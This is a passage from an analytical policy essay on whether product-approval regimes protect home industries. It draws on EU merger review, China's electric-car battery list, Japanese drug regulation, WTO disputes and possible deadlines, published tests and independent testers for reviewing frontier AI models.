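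An average over 25 years can hide bias in a particular period or kind of case. Aktas, de Bodt and Roll had concluded in *European M&A Regulation is Protectionist* that the Commission intervened more when a merger threatened European firms with more competition. They identified these mergers from share prices. If rivals' shares fall when two companies announce a merger, investors expect the merged company to compete harder, which is usually good for customers. A regulator protecting customers has little reason to object to such a merger, but one protecting European rivals has reason to. Among 290 proposals from the 1990s, the Commission was more likely to intervene against foreign buyers when European rivals' shares had fallen.

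In *Market reactions to European merger regulation*, Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues (2011) added 184 proposals from 2001 to 2007 and found that the bias they had earlier found in the Commission's decisions had disappeared. They date the change to around 2002, when a European court overturned three of the Commission's prohibitions and criticised its economic analysis. The new sample is small enough that they could have missed a smaller bias. It also covers only listed companies, so it is much less complete than the one Bradford and colleagues used.

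Dinc and Erel (2013), in *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, collected national governments' reactions to large merger attempts in the European Union between 1997 and 2006. They found widespread opposition to foreign buyers, which was stronger where far-right parties were strong and governments weak. This opposition affected whether the mergers went through and deterred foreign companies from bidding for other companies in the same country.

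Both findings can be true because they concern different officials. The Commission applies a competition test to every merger, publishes its decisions and can lose in court. A national minister can tell a newspaper that a foreign takeover of the country's largest bank is unwelcome without making a formal decision that a court could review. Unlike the Commission, the minister also answers to voters who may care about national ownership.

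The two findings may be connected. If the minister's remark scares off the bidder before it notifies the Commission, the takeover never enters the record that Bradford and colleagues analysed. The foreign bids that do reach the Commission may then be less controversial, which would help explain why it challenged them slightly less often. Bradford and colleagues' result is still strong evidence against bias in the Commission itself, but it does not show that foreign buyers faced no obstacles in Europe.

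Unequal treatment by nationality is weaker evidence of favouritism in national security screening, which treats foreign buyers differently on purpose. Godsell, Lel and Miller, in *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization*, link American screening of foreign investment to a fall in takeovers, mainly of research-intensive firms in industries related to national security. They interpret this as techno-nationalism, but an official worried only about military secrets would focus on the same firms.

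### The applications missing from the AI record

China's filing lists are the best public data on AI approvals, because researchers can use them to count approvals by company and period. The American review of frontier models has no comparable record.

The Chinese lists leave out submission dates and unsuccessful applications, so they cannot show whether foreign firms wait longer or fail more often than domestic ones.

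An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose an authority receives 100 applications from home firms and 40 from foreign firms.

| | Home firms | Foreign firms |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, after four months on average | 90 | 10 |
| Still waiting after 18 months | 0 | 20 |
| Refused or withdrawn | 10 | 10 |
| Share approved | 90% | 25% |

The authority publishes a list of 100 approved products, ten of them foreign. The list would be the same if only 11 foreign firms had applied and ten had passed. Adding the approved products' submission dates would not help, because the home and foreign firms on the list both waited four months, and the foreign firms that have waited 18 months are not on it.

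Complete figures would show a difference to explain, and researchers could then compare the products. The figures alone would not prove bias, since the 30 unsuccessful foreign products might have been worse.

Favouritism is also hard to detect when few foreign firms apply. Suppose officials refuse one application in five, whoever submits it, and five foreign firms apply. There is about a 26 per cent chance that officials will refuse at least two of them, so a foreign refusal rate at least double the normal one could easily occur by luck. Only two of the seven phone makers that China cleared in July 2026 were foreign, and the American government is known to have held back only two developers' models that June. Bradford and colleagues could use thousands of cases, while a researcher studying AI approvals may have to rely on the details of a few.

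The timing test has the same weakness. Apple's application reportedly stalled during a trade dispute, which fits a political explanation. To test that explanation, researchers would need to know whether other American applications stalled at the same time and whether Korean ones went through, but hardly any such applications are publicly known.

Testing products after release is a more promising way to detect favouritism with AI than with medicines. A drug's side effects can take years to emerge, but a researcher can put the same thousand questions to every approved chatbot in a few days, and to a foreign chatbot awaiting approval if it is on sale elsewhere. Anthropic did something similar after the Commerce Department's directive in June, when it checked whether competing models could find the same software flaws as Fable. If approved home models did worse than a foreign model that officials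 were holding back, the officials would need to explain the delay.

Researchers would have to run such a test soon after approval, and on the version that officials saw. Chinese developers can usually replace a filed model without filing again, so a chatbot that fails the questions today may have passed them honestly a year ago. The results would also depend on who marked the answers, especially the political ones. A foreign developer may also have prepared a separate Chinese version that nobody outside the review can use.

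## Whether protected industries become competitive

Approval decisions that keep foreign rivals out should raise home firms' market share while the barrier lasts, but a firm can hold most of a closed market and still be unable to sell anything abroad. Whether home firms have become competitive is clear only once they face the same rivals without help, either abroad or at home after the barrier is gone.

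China's battery makers are the best case for protection, and the drug industries of Japan and France are a well-known case against it.

### China's list of battery makers

In 2015 China's industry ministry set conditions for makers of electric-car batteries, covering production capacity, safety and research, and began publishing a list of companies that met them. Carmakers could still sell cars with unlisted batteries, so this was not strictly approval before sale. The list mattered because of subsidies, which could equal 40 per cent of a car's price, according to Argus' *China keeps EV sector shut for Korean battery producers* (2019).

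Accounts differ on how openly the ministry tied its battery list to subsidies. The car-industry news site Gasgoo reports that the conditions required a listed battery for subsidy. Caixin's *GM on Hunt for Chinese Battery Suppliers* (2017) reports that the ministry had called its battery list and its subsidy list unrelated, and that carmakers learned otherwise in April 2016 from a technical centre that helped compile the subsidy list.

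The list eventually named 57 companies, all Chinese. In June 2016 the ministry left out South Korea's two largest makers, LG Chem and Samsung SDI, although both produced batteries in China (Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Hit By Battery Troubles* (2016)). Two Chinese carmakers then dropped LG Chem. By December 2017 General Motors, which bought all its electric-car batteries from LG Chem, was looking for a Chinese supplier. A third Korean company, SK Innovation, suspended production at its Chinese joint venture in early 2017, according to SMM's *what kind of opponents will we face*.

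In November 2016, the ministry also proposed raising the minimum capacity for subsidies forty-fold, to 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. According to the consultancy Control Risks, Chinese media reported that only two producers, both Chinese, were large enough. The draft would have excluded most of the Chinese companies on the list as well.

The Korean trade site The Elec attributes the exclusion of LG Chem and Samsung SDI from the ministry's list to China's anger over an American missile defence system in South Korea. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the list had no Japanese companies either, and Seoul announced the deployment only in July 2016, after the ministry had left them out. The state-owned China Daily gave a simpler reason in *China abolishes list of battery makers for electric cars* (Li, 2019), reporting that the ministry first published the list to spur the growth of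 China's battery sector.

The missile dispute may help explain why the exclusion lasted. In May 2018 the Korean makers' Chinese units joined a newer list, according to ETNews, but carmakers that used their batteries still got no subsidy. In April 2019 the ministry gave preliminary approval to five models with Korean batteries, then ruled in May that they did not qualify.

The ministry abolished the original list effective 21 June 2019 (SMM's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology abolishes the Standard conditions* (2019)). In March 2020 the subsidy list included two cars with Korean batteries, including Tesla's Shanghai-built Model 3, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Includes Two Electric Vehicle Models Equipped with Korean Company Batteries*.

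### CATL at home and abroad

The largest winner was Contemporary Amperex Technology (CATL), founded in 2011. It made 27 per cent of China's batteries in 2017 and had 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2018, according to China Daily (2019). In 2021, two years after the list ended, its share was 52.1 per cent (CnEVPost, 2022).

Chinese battery makers now lead outside China too. From January to September 2026, six of them supplied 56.4 per cent of the electric-car batteries used outside China, up from 43.1 per cent a year earlier, while the share of the three Korean makers fell from 38.2 to 26.5 per cent. 凤凰网财经's *韩国供应商纷纷找上宁德时代* (2026) reports these figures from the Korean firm SNE Research and adds that Ford makes battery cells in Michigan with technology licensed from CATL.

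A weak American market explains part of the Korean decline. 新浪汽车's *全球EV电池市场* (2026) reports that battery use in North America fell by 20.6 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, and that LG's sales there fell by 42.1 per cent. But LG also lost market share in Europe, where its sales grew by 13.2 per cent in a market that grew by 34.6 per cent.

### How much the list contributed

A company that grows under protection might have grown without it. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, tried to separate the effect of protection from growth that would have happened anyway, using data on electric-car sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers estimated them from car prices. They estimated how buyers respond to prices, used that to infer the profit margins of carmakers and battery makers, and treated most of what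 remained as cost.

They then measured how costs fell as each battery maker gained experience. Efficient companies sell more anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of experience. To avoid this, they used differences in experience that came from government policy, since a company whose customers sold cars in a country with generous subsidies gained experience faster. They found that each doubling of a company's total output cut its unit cost by 7.5 per cent, and that this learning by doing explained 35.5 per cent of the fall in battery costs.

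Finally, they simulated the industry with and without the list. They estimated that the list raised Chinese battery makers' sales by 24 per cent between 2016 and 2020 and cut other makers' sales by 14 per cent.

| Group | Estimated effect of the list |
|---|---|
| Chinese battery makers | $3.17 billion more profit |
| Chinese car buyers | $0.80 billion loss |
| Chinese carmakers | Lower profits in 2016 and 2017, higher in 2018–2020; a small gain overall |
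| Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada | $5.88 billion loss |

China therefore gained about $2.4 billion, plus the carmakers' small gain, while the world as a whole lost about $3.5 billion. In a revised version of the study, the estimated learning rate is 9.2 per cent and the estimated loss abroad is $7.64 billion, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI.

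China's subsidies for car buyers had a much larger effect. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Barwick and colleagues estimate that the subsidies cost $22.27 billion, added over 2.7 million car sales in China and produced a gain of $32.27 billion after subtracting that cost. China kept 92.6 per cent of the gain, or about $30 billion, because few of its cars were imported and most used domestic batteries.

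The timing of the list also mattered. In 2014, batteries cost an estimated $750 per kilowatt-hour from Chinese companies, $650 from Korean ones and $550 from Japanese ones. At a learning rate of 7.5 per cent, a Chinese company had to double its cumulative output about four times, to sixteen times its starting level, to reach the Japanese cost. That is feasible for a company that has made very few batteries but much harder for one that has already made many. If China had introduced the list five years later, the battery makers' extra profit would have been about a tenth as large, and the country as a whole would have lost.

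The simulation leaves out companies' decisions about where to build factories, so it cannot show how much more LG Chem would have invested in China without the list. It also starts in 2013, when Chinese companies were already fairly close behind. Chinese battery and electric-drive research was about ten years behind Japan's in 2000 but less than two years behind by 2005, according to *How China Beat the US in Electric Vehicle Manufacturing* in Issues in Science and Technology. CATL received battery-pack know-how from BMW's Chinese joint venture, according to Caixin's *Newcomer Surges to Top of Electric-Vehicle Battery Market* (2018). The list probably helped companies that were already catching up do so faster.

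### Medicines in Japan, France and Britain

Lacy Glenn Thomas, an American scholar of business strategy, found the opposite result in medicines. He argued that France's protective regime left it with weak drug firms, while Britain's demanding reviews pushed British firms towards drugs that sold worldwide. The reasoning is that a strict review makes minor drugs unprofitable. If testing costs $100 million, a company will not develop a slightly altered drug that would earn $60 million at home. If the regulator accepts $20 million of tests, that drug is a good investment, and the company may never learn to make anything better. (The figures are invented.)

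In *The Japanese Pharmaceutical Industry*, Thomas argued that Japan's drug industry had not become competitive. He cited four kinds of evidence: drug prices and sales that fell over a product's life, declining registrations, declining launches, and a share of the home market that he considered inflated. The home market share is the most relevant to protection, because a company that was good at finding drugs should do nearly as well abroad as at home. A few Japanese companies did develop drugs that sold worldwide, but most remained focused on Japan.

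Japan's drug industry looked very successful while it was protected, producing nearly 30 per cent of all new drugs introduced in the 1980s, according to ITIF's *Lessons From the Rise and Fall of Japan’s Life-Sciences Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). This is an obvious objection to Thomas's argument, but the argument still holds if many of those drugs had few buyers outside Japan, which a count of new drugs does not show.

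Price controls are the main rival explanation for the decline of Japan's drug industry, whose share of the sector's worldwide value added fell by 70 per cent between 1995 and 2018. ITIF considers them the most damaging of several causes, including lower public spending on research and weak links between universities and industry. Drug companies have an interest in blaming price controls, and ITIF generally takes industry's side, but the explanation is plausible. If the state keeps cutting a drug's price after launch, a company earns more from a series of minor new products than from one lasting success.

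The timing does not show why Japan's drug industry declined. Japan began to accept more foreign trial data in 1985, so the decline could have come from lower prices or from exposing firms that protection had left weak to foreign competition. Drug approval was also only one of five policies through which health policy served as "implicit industrial policy", according to the scholar Michael Reich, cited in ITIF's *How Japan Squandered Its Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness* (2022).

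The British comparison has a similar weakness. British drug companies expanded abroad earlier than German ones, which could explain their success even if strict reviews had no effect. With only a handful of countries to compare, Thomas could not isolate one cause.

China's recent experience gives his argument some support. From 2015 its drug agency became stricter with domestic firms and more open to foreign ones. Chinese companies then became much better at developing new drugs, and by 2025 they led the agency's approvals. Other causes, such as investment and returning scientists, may have mattered more.

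### What separated batteries from medicines

A large home market is not enough to make a protected industry competitive. Japan was a large drug market too, and its drug companies still declined. Size helped the battery makers because they learned to waste less material as they made more batteries, but a drug company that sells twice as many pills learns very little about how to find its next drug.

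China's electric car market also grew for reasons unrelated to the list. Six large cities paid subsidies and also restricted licence plates for petrol cars. In those cities, a free plate for an electric car was comparable in value to the early cash subsidies, according to *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026).

Competition among domestic firms partly replaced foreign competition. OptimumNano, a Chinese company, was the world's fourth-largest battery maker in 2017 and is no longer in the top ten. But Barwick and colleagues found that the list concentrated sales in CATL and BYD, which let those two learn faster. A government that protects 57 companies equally might get more competition but less learning.

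Demanding customers matter too. China tied its subsidies to cars' driving range, which gave carmakers a reason to want better batteries, and CATL had to satisfy BMW and Daimler. Japan's repeated drug trials were expensive, especially for foreign firms, but they required companies to prove the same thing again rather than show that a drug was better than existing ones.

Experience must also be useful in other countries. A battery maker that learns to produce fewer faulty cells in Fujian can do the same in Hungary. Knowledge specific to one country's hospitals or roads helps a home firm compete there against foreign rivals that lack it, but is of little use abroad.

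### Chinese AI models

Foreign developers now choose Chinese models without any government steering them. Users include American companies and South Korea's Naver. In Anthropic's tests, one of the Chinese models found the same software flaws as Fable.

China's filing procedure is unlikely to be what made Chinese AI developers competitive. They would have had most of the Chinese market without it because their main American rivals are absent, although the procedure does move business to them. Alibaba opened Qwen to the public in September 2023, about a month after the rules took effect, so it must have built the model before the rules could have protected it.

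The filing tests are demanding, but they are mostly about politics. Training a model to refuse certain questions about the Communist Party does not make it more useful to a Korean developer. Competition among Chinese developers better explains their progress, as more than 1,200 services have completed the filing procedure, though many are minor.

Skilled engineers probably matter most, because China had them before it had an approval procedure for AI. Open release explains much of the use abroad. Foreign companies can run an open model on their own computers without paying the developer, so popularity abroad brings in much less money than battery exports do. Open release also spreads what developers learn. Barwick and colleagues estimated, though imprecisely, that a battery maker learned only 4.4 per cent as much from a domestic rival's output as from its own. But anyone can study an open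 model, so a government that protects its developer cannot keep the benefits at home.

American chip controls have both hindered and helped Chinese AI developers. The developers have less computing power than they would like, which holds back their models, but the shortage also gives them a reason to make models that are cheap to run, which appeal to customers everywhere.

### Chinese driving software

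Driving software looks more like a protected industry. Chinese companies sold city driving functions throughout Tesla's wait for approval. Several of them compete closely at home, and each can learn from the data its cars collect on the road.

These are all domestic sales, though, and the companies' ability to compete abroad has hardly been tested. The American ban on Chinese driving software keeps them out of the United States. In Europe they could compete directly with Tesla if the Commission grants its exemption and then opens the general rules to every manufacturer.

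Much of what Tesla's rivals in China have learned may not transfer to other markets. A system trained on Chinese data learns about Chinese junctions, scooters and signs, just as Tesla's system learns about European ones from European data. Skills such as predicting what a pedestrian will do are more general. The 21 months between Tesla's two Chinese releases therefore probably improved its rivals' position in China more than their prospects in Germany.

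### Who pays for protection

Buyers are the first to lose from a delayed approval, and their loss depends on how good the best available substitute is. Suppose that, in a hypothetical market, 5 million people would each value a foreign AI assistant at $10 a month more than the best domestic one. They would lose about $1 billion from a 21-month delay. If domestic assistants were nearly as good and the difference were only $2, they would lose $210 million. Chinese car buyers lost fairly little from the battery list because Chinese batteries improved quickly. By contrast, a patient waiting for the only drug that treats a rare disease has no substitute.

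Rules that favour local production can also undermine a policy's main purpose. *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) examines American electric-car subsidies that depended on local content. It finds that these conditions quadrupled the expansion of American battery-cell factories, but raised costs enough to eliminate more than half of the extra electric-car sales that unconditional subsidies would have produced.

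Protection also hurts domestic firms that use the protected product. Some Chinese carmakers had to switch to more expensive domestic batteries in 2016 and 2017, and their profits fell until the domestic battery makers caught up. With AI, the harm could reach almost every industry, since banks, laboratories and software companies all use the models. China limited this harm by exempting internal use from its filing rules. The American proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work would similarly hurt contractors that rely on them.

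Other governments may also respond with similar rules. China withdrew the battery list amid criticism from foreign firms and governments, though no government brought a formal trade case against it. In 2022 the United States made its electric-car subsidies depend on batteries from North America or its trade partners, and the European Union is considering proposals to tie some subsidies and public purchases to local production. CATL now has European factories, and buys copper foil for them from a Korean company's plant in Hungary. It may soon depend on European officials to decide whether this production is local enough, much as LG Chem depended on Chinese officials in 2016.

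## Trade law, deadlines and review as limits on discretion

No government brought a trade case against China's battery list. LG Chem could not have brought one, because only governments can complain to the World Trade Organization. A company that suspects an approving authority of favouritism has to persuade its own government to act, or rely on the deadlines and appeals in the approving country's law.

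### What governments have promised

The main text for goods is the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which covers compulsory product rules and the procedures for checking that products meet them. A government must treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones, and its rules must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety, health or national security. Where appropriate, rules should specify a product's performance rather than its design. China's WAPI standard would have been hard to defend under this last requirement.

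The duty of equal treatment covers rules that discriminate only in practice. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and most of the menthol ones were American. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer hears appeals, ruled against the ban. It accepted that a rule may burden imports more heavily if the burden "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". The United States argued that banning menthol would drive addicted smokers to a black market, but the Appellate Body pointed out that they could still buy ordinary cigarettes. The United States kept the exemption and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

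The agreement also regulates how officials handle an application. They must assess products as quickly as possible and may not put foreign products behind domestic ones in the queue. They must publish the normal processing time or give it to the applicant on request, check promptly whether a file is complete, identify every gap in it, and explain any delay if asked. They may demand only the information they need. If a maker changes an approved product, officials may reassess it only as far as the change requires. On paper, these duties address most of the ways an authority can favour a firm by managing its file. The duties are less useful against a vague standard, and to prove queue-jumping, a foreign government needs application dates, which few authorities publish.

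### When an AI model is a service

These duties apply only to goods. A model built into a phone or car is part of a good, but a chatbot that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which a separate WTO agreement covers. Under that agreement, a government must give foreign firms market access and equal treatment with domestic firms only in sectors it has listed in its commitments. Hoekman and Meagher (2013), in *China – Electronic Payment Services*, count 21 services disputes among the 454 that governments had brought by the end of 2012. They think the number is small more because obligations are limited than because governments behave well.

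Most countries wrote their lists of covered sectors in the 1990s, and China's dates from 2001, so a complaint about China's filing procedure would depend partly on whether a chatbot belongs under an old heading such as data processing. Even in a listed sector, officials only have to decide within a "reasonable period of time". The same model might therefore be covered by stronger trade rules when it is built into a phone than when it is offered on a website.

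A government must not treat one member's firms worse than another's, and this duty covers nearly all services, listed or not. The United States could invoke it to argue that China penalized Apple for being American, since officials let Samsung sell phones with Baidu's AI two and a half years before they cleared Apple's. The United States would still have to show that the two cases were comparable, and the regulator holds the files needed to do so.

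China could reply that it was protecting "public morals", which the WTO agreements allow. It made that argument in a dispute over books and films, which only state-chosen companies could import because they also checked the content. In 2009 the Appellate Body rejected the defence because officials could have checked the content themselves and let other companies import it. The same reasoning could be used against the rule that registered apps must use a model already filed in China, if officials had another workable way to control a foreign model's answers.

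### The security exception

A government can set aside most of these duties by invoking national security. The goods and services agreements both let a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether security justifies a trade restriction, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, a panel examining Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit ruled that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and Russia won because the panel found that one did. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they saw no sufficiently grave emergency. On that reading, the United States could defend its restrictions on Huawei more easily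 than a router rule that also covers Finland.

The EU, like the United States, has relied on the security exception. In July 2026 it told other WTO members that it had in effect suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Governments could make the same argument about frontier AI, since officials already describe the strongest models as weapons.

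### Modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s, European law let companies sell genetically modified crops that had passed a safety assessment. Approvals then stopped, and in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing such crops. No law forbade approval, and the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO at the time) categorically denied before the WTO that a moratorium existed, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

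The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in May 2003, and a panel reported 40 months later. It decided the case under a related agreement on food safety and plant and animal health, which requires approval procedures to be completed "without undue delay". The panel found that a de facto moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003, and that 24 of the 27 products in dispute had suffered undue delay. It looked more at the reasons for the delay than at its length. Officials who were unsure about the science could refuse a product or approve it with conditions, but uncertainty alone did not justify leaving the application undecided.

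The complainants lost most of their other claims against the undeclared moratorium. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel treated it as a procedural decision, not as a health measure. The Communities therefore did not need a risk assessment to justify it. The panel applied a stricter test to several member states' open bans on crops that the Communities had already approved, and it condemned all of those bans because no adequate risk assessment supported them.

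The panel did not find that officials had discriminated to protect European farmers or seed companies. Bayer and other European firms had applications in the same queue, and many European voters disliked genetically modified food.

The ruling also had little force against the general moratorium. The panel made no recommendation about the moratorium because officials had approved one relevant product after the case began, according to the *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* from the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed with the Communities to suspend the request.

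The dispute has continued since. A WTO news item (2010) reports that by December 2010 the EU counted 34 authorisations since the panel began, while the United States complained that there had been none since August. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States still complained of "undue delays". Three months later the EU submitted another status report and maintained that the ruling did not cover its approval system. In June and July 2026 its member states neither approved nor rejected several crops, and the Commission then approved some of them itself, so products are still approved, but slowly.

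### Card networks in China

In 2002 the Chinese government and central bank set up China UnionPay, a company owned by about 80 Chinese banks, to process card payments. Every card for payments in yuan had to carry UnionPay's logo, every terminal had to accept its cards, and UnionPay had to handle all yuan payments between different banks, according to USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Electronic Payment Services*. Visa and Mastercard could reach Chinese customers only through jointly branded cards, which used the foreign network abroad. France and Belgium also had single bank-owned networks, so having one is not suspicious in itself, but China differed in requiring everyone to use it.

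The United States complained in September 2010, and a panel reported in July 2012. As Hoekman and Meagher explain, the panel found that several rules favoured UnionPay over foreign suppliers, in breach of China's promise of equal treatment. But it rejected most of the market access claims. Although UnionPay had no competitors, the panel could not classify it as a legal monopoly because no written rule kept foreign companies out.

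China did not appeal, and it reported in July 2013 that it had repealed five measures and stopped applying others. A month earlier, according to press reports, officials had prohibited a Mastercard venture with a Hong Kong-based firm. China formally opened the market in June 2015, when it let foreign companies apply for licences. Applicants needed approval to prepare, then a licence to operate.

| Network | Approval to prepare | Licence | Start of business | Ownership |
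|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 2018 | 2020 | 2020 | Joint venture |
| Mastercard | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | Joint venture |
| Visa | October 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | Wholly foreign-owned |

The dates come from Xinhua's *China approves Visa subsidiary application to establish bank card clearing institution* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Visa Wins Approval to Set Up China's First Wholly Foreign-Owned Bank Card* (2026). Visa has a year to prepare before it applies to open. It reached this first stage of approval 14 years after the United States won the case.

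Visa's wish to enter without a partner may explain part of its wait, since both of its rivals accepted one. But Digital Transactions' *New U.S.-China Trade Deal Provides for U.S. Payments Expansion in China* reports that the January 2020 deal between the United States and China had allowed full foreign ownership. Politics seems to have helped Visa more than the ruling did. President Trump raised Visa's access with President Xi in May 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump urges Xi to allow Visa access to China payments market* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Visa gets approval to prepare for domestic business in China* (2026), the consultant George Chen calls the October approval a "goodwill gesture" before the two presidents' next meeting.

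Both cases show that a ruling against a delay does not necessarily lead to an approval. A WTO panel can ask a government to bring its measures into line with the rules, but it cannot issue a licence or award a company damages. China could comply by repealing the rules that favoured UnionPay and still have discretion over each application under a new procedure. If it refused to comply, the winning government could raise tariffs, which might hurt China's exporters but would not directly help the applicant.

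The process is also too slow for AI. The payments panel reported 22 months after the complaint. A model whose earning power halves every six months would have about 8 per cent of it left when the panel reported, and about 2 per cent when China's compliance period ended.

### Dispute settlement in 2026

Even a slow ruling may now have no legal effect. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments to it. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created obligations that governments never agreed to.

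A government that loses a WTO dispute can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the panel's ruling does not become final. The United States did this in February 2026 with a ruling against some of its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). WTO members are discussing whether to make panel reports final, but the EU said in July that conditions were not right for resuming full reform talks.

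Some WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. A European complaint about a Chinese AI approval could therefore end in a binding decision, but in a dispute between China and the United States, either side could block a ruling.

Governments still settle many disputes without a ruling. Of 27 completed cases against China between 2001 and 2021, 15 ended in settlement, according to *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*. In one, China abolished a tax rebate that favoured domestic chipmakers. A written tax rule is much easier to challenge than an unanswered application, because both sides can read the rule and confirm its repeal.

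### Publishing the test

The approving country's own law can limit discretion more directly. If an authority publishes its test, an applicant can check its product in advance, and outsiders can see whether a rival passed on easier terms. Publishing the test also seems to help honest regulators approve products faster, since Stern found that the FDA approved medical devices more quickly once it had published objective guidelines.

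A published AI test quickly becomes less useful because developers can train their models on its questions and attackers can study them. Even a secret test may stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones within months.

An authority could instead publish the method and the pass mark, keep the current questions secret, and release each set of questions once it is retired. Researchers could then use the old questions to retest every model approved under them. China publishes its pass marks but not the questions that officials use, while the United States has published neither. Retired hacking questions might still help attackers, so officials may have to show those only to outside experts with security clearance. Writing new sets also costs money. A model that passed an old set might fail the new one, so applicants would need to know which set applied to them.

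### Deadlines and approval by default

A deadline constrains officials only if missing it has consequences. Under approval by default, an application is approved unless the authority objects in time. From 1938 to 1962, for example, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate. Each time the company resubmitted its application, a new 60-day period began, and her repeated requests for more evidence kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects.

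Thalidomide was a German drug, and until the birth defects became known, outsiders could not easily have told FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's requests for more data from obstruction of a foreign product. A law that stopped officials from restarting the review clock would have hindered her as well as a protectionist.

Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for reviewing drugs, in return for fees from drug companies. A drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses the date, but the agency comes under political pressure. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare,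 so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no reliable difference. The researchers corrected their data and said the pattern held, and a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The comparison group included drugs that took even longer, which weakens the possible explanation that drugs still undecided near the deadline are harder cases.

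Deadlines can still do more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee programme saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

Approval by default suits hosted AI models better than open ones, because a developer can switch off a hosted model if officials miss a danger. A sensible rule might therefore let a hosted model go ahead if officials have not responded within 30 days, allow them to pause the clock once, and require an explicit decision for an open model. The time limit would also have to run until public release, unlike the one in the American order.

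### Reasons, appeals and secret evidence

When regulators must give reasons for a decision, a court can test those reasons, as the e-cigarette case showed. The duty takes up staff time, and it may encourage officials to ask for unnecessary evidence to protect themselves on appeal. The American frontier-model order gives developers no such rights.

A company can sometimes appeal a government decision that rests on secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not question the president's judgement about security, and Ralls did not keep the wind farms. An AI developer with the same right could at least learn what officials thought was wrong with its model.

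The speed of review matters more. If a model's earning power halves every six months, a developer that can't sell it during a six-month appeal loses half of the model's lifetime sales, even if it wins. Courts can suspend an order while they consider a case, but judges will hesitate to do that when officials warn of cyberattacks.

### Independent testers and foreign approvals

An authority can also hand the testing to outside laboratories, which have less reason to protect home industry but may favor the companies that pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund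 and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut pollution.

The same design would suit AI, with developers paying into a fund and the authority choosing testers at random from a list. The list would be short, because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them depend on developers for access. Testers would also need the model itself before release, which increases the risk of theft. The authority would still decide what counts as a pass, so this remedy limits officials' control over the evidence but not over the standard.

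When a country recognizes a foreign approval, the applicant does not have to repeat the test. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should accept foreign test results where possible, if they trust them. Since 2024 Britain has offered faster review of medicines already approved by certain foreign regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan. A country that recognizes foreign approvals gives up some control, and an applicant may seek out the most lenient regulator, as critics feared when Tesla chose the Dutch one.

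Governments have little scope to recognise each other's AI approvals so far. The EU does not approve general-purpose models before release, the American test is classified, and few governments would want to accept China's political test. Allied governments could more easily share results on narrow questions, such as whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and each could apply its own limit to the same evidence.

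### A statute for frontier models

In 2026 both the Center for American Progress and Anthropic asked for a statutory review of frontier models, and the Center wants courts to oversee it. Congress could set a time limit for the review by copying the rule for emergency court orders. A federal judge can issue such an order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule, officials could stop a dangerous release immediately but would have to persuade a judge within two weeks to keep it blocked. The government would bear the burden of proof and the risk of delay, which pre-market approval normally places on the applicant.

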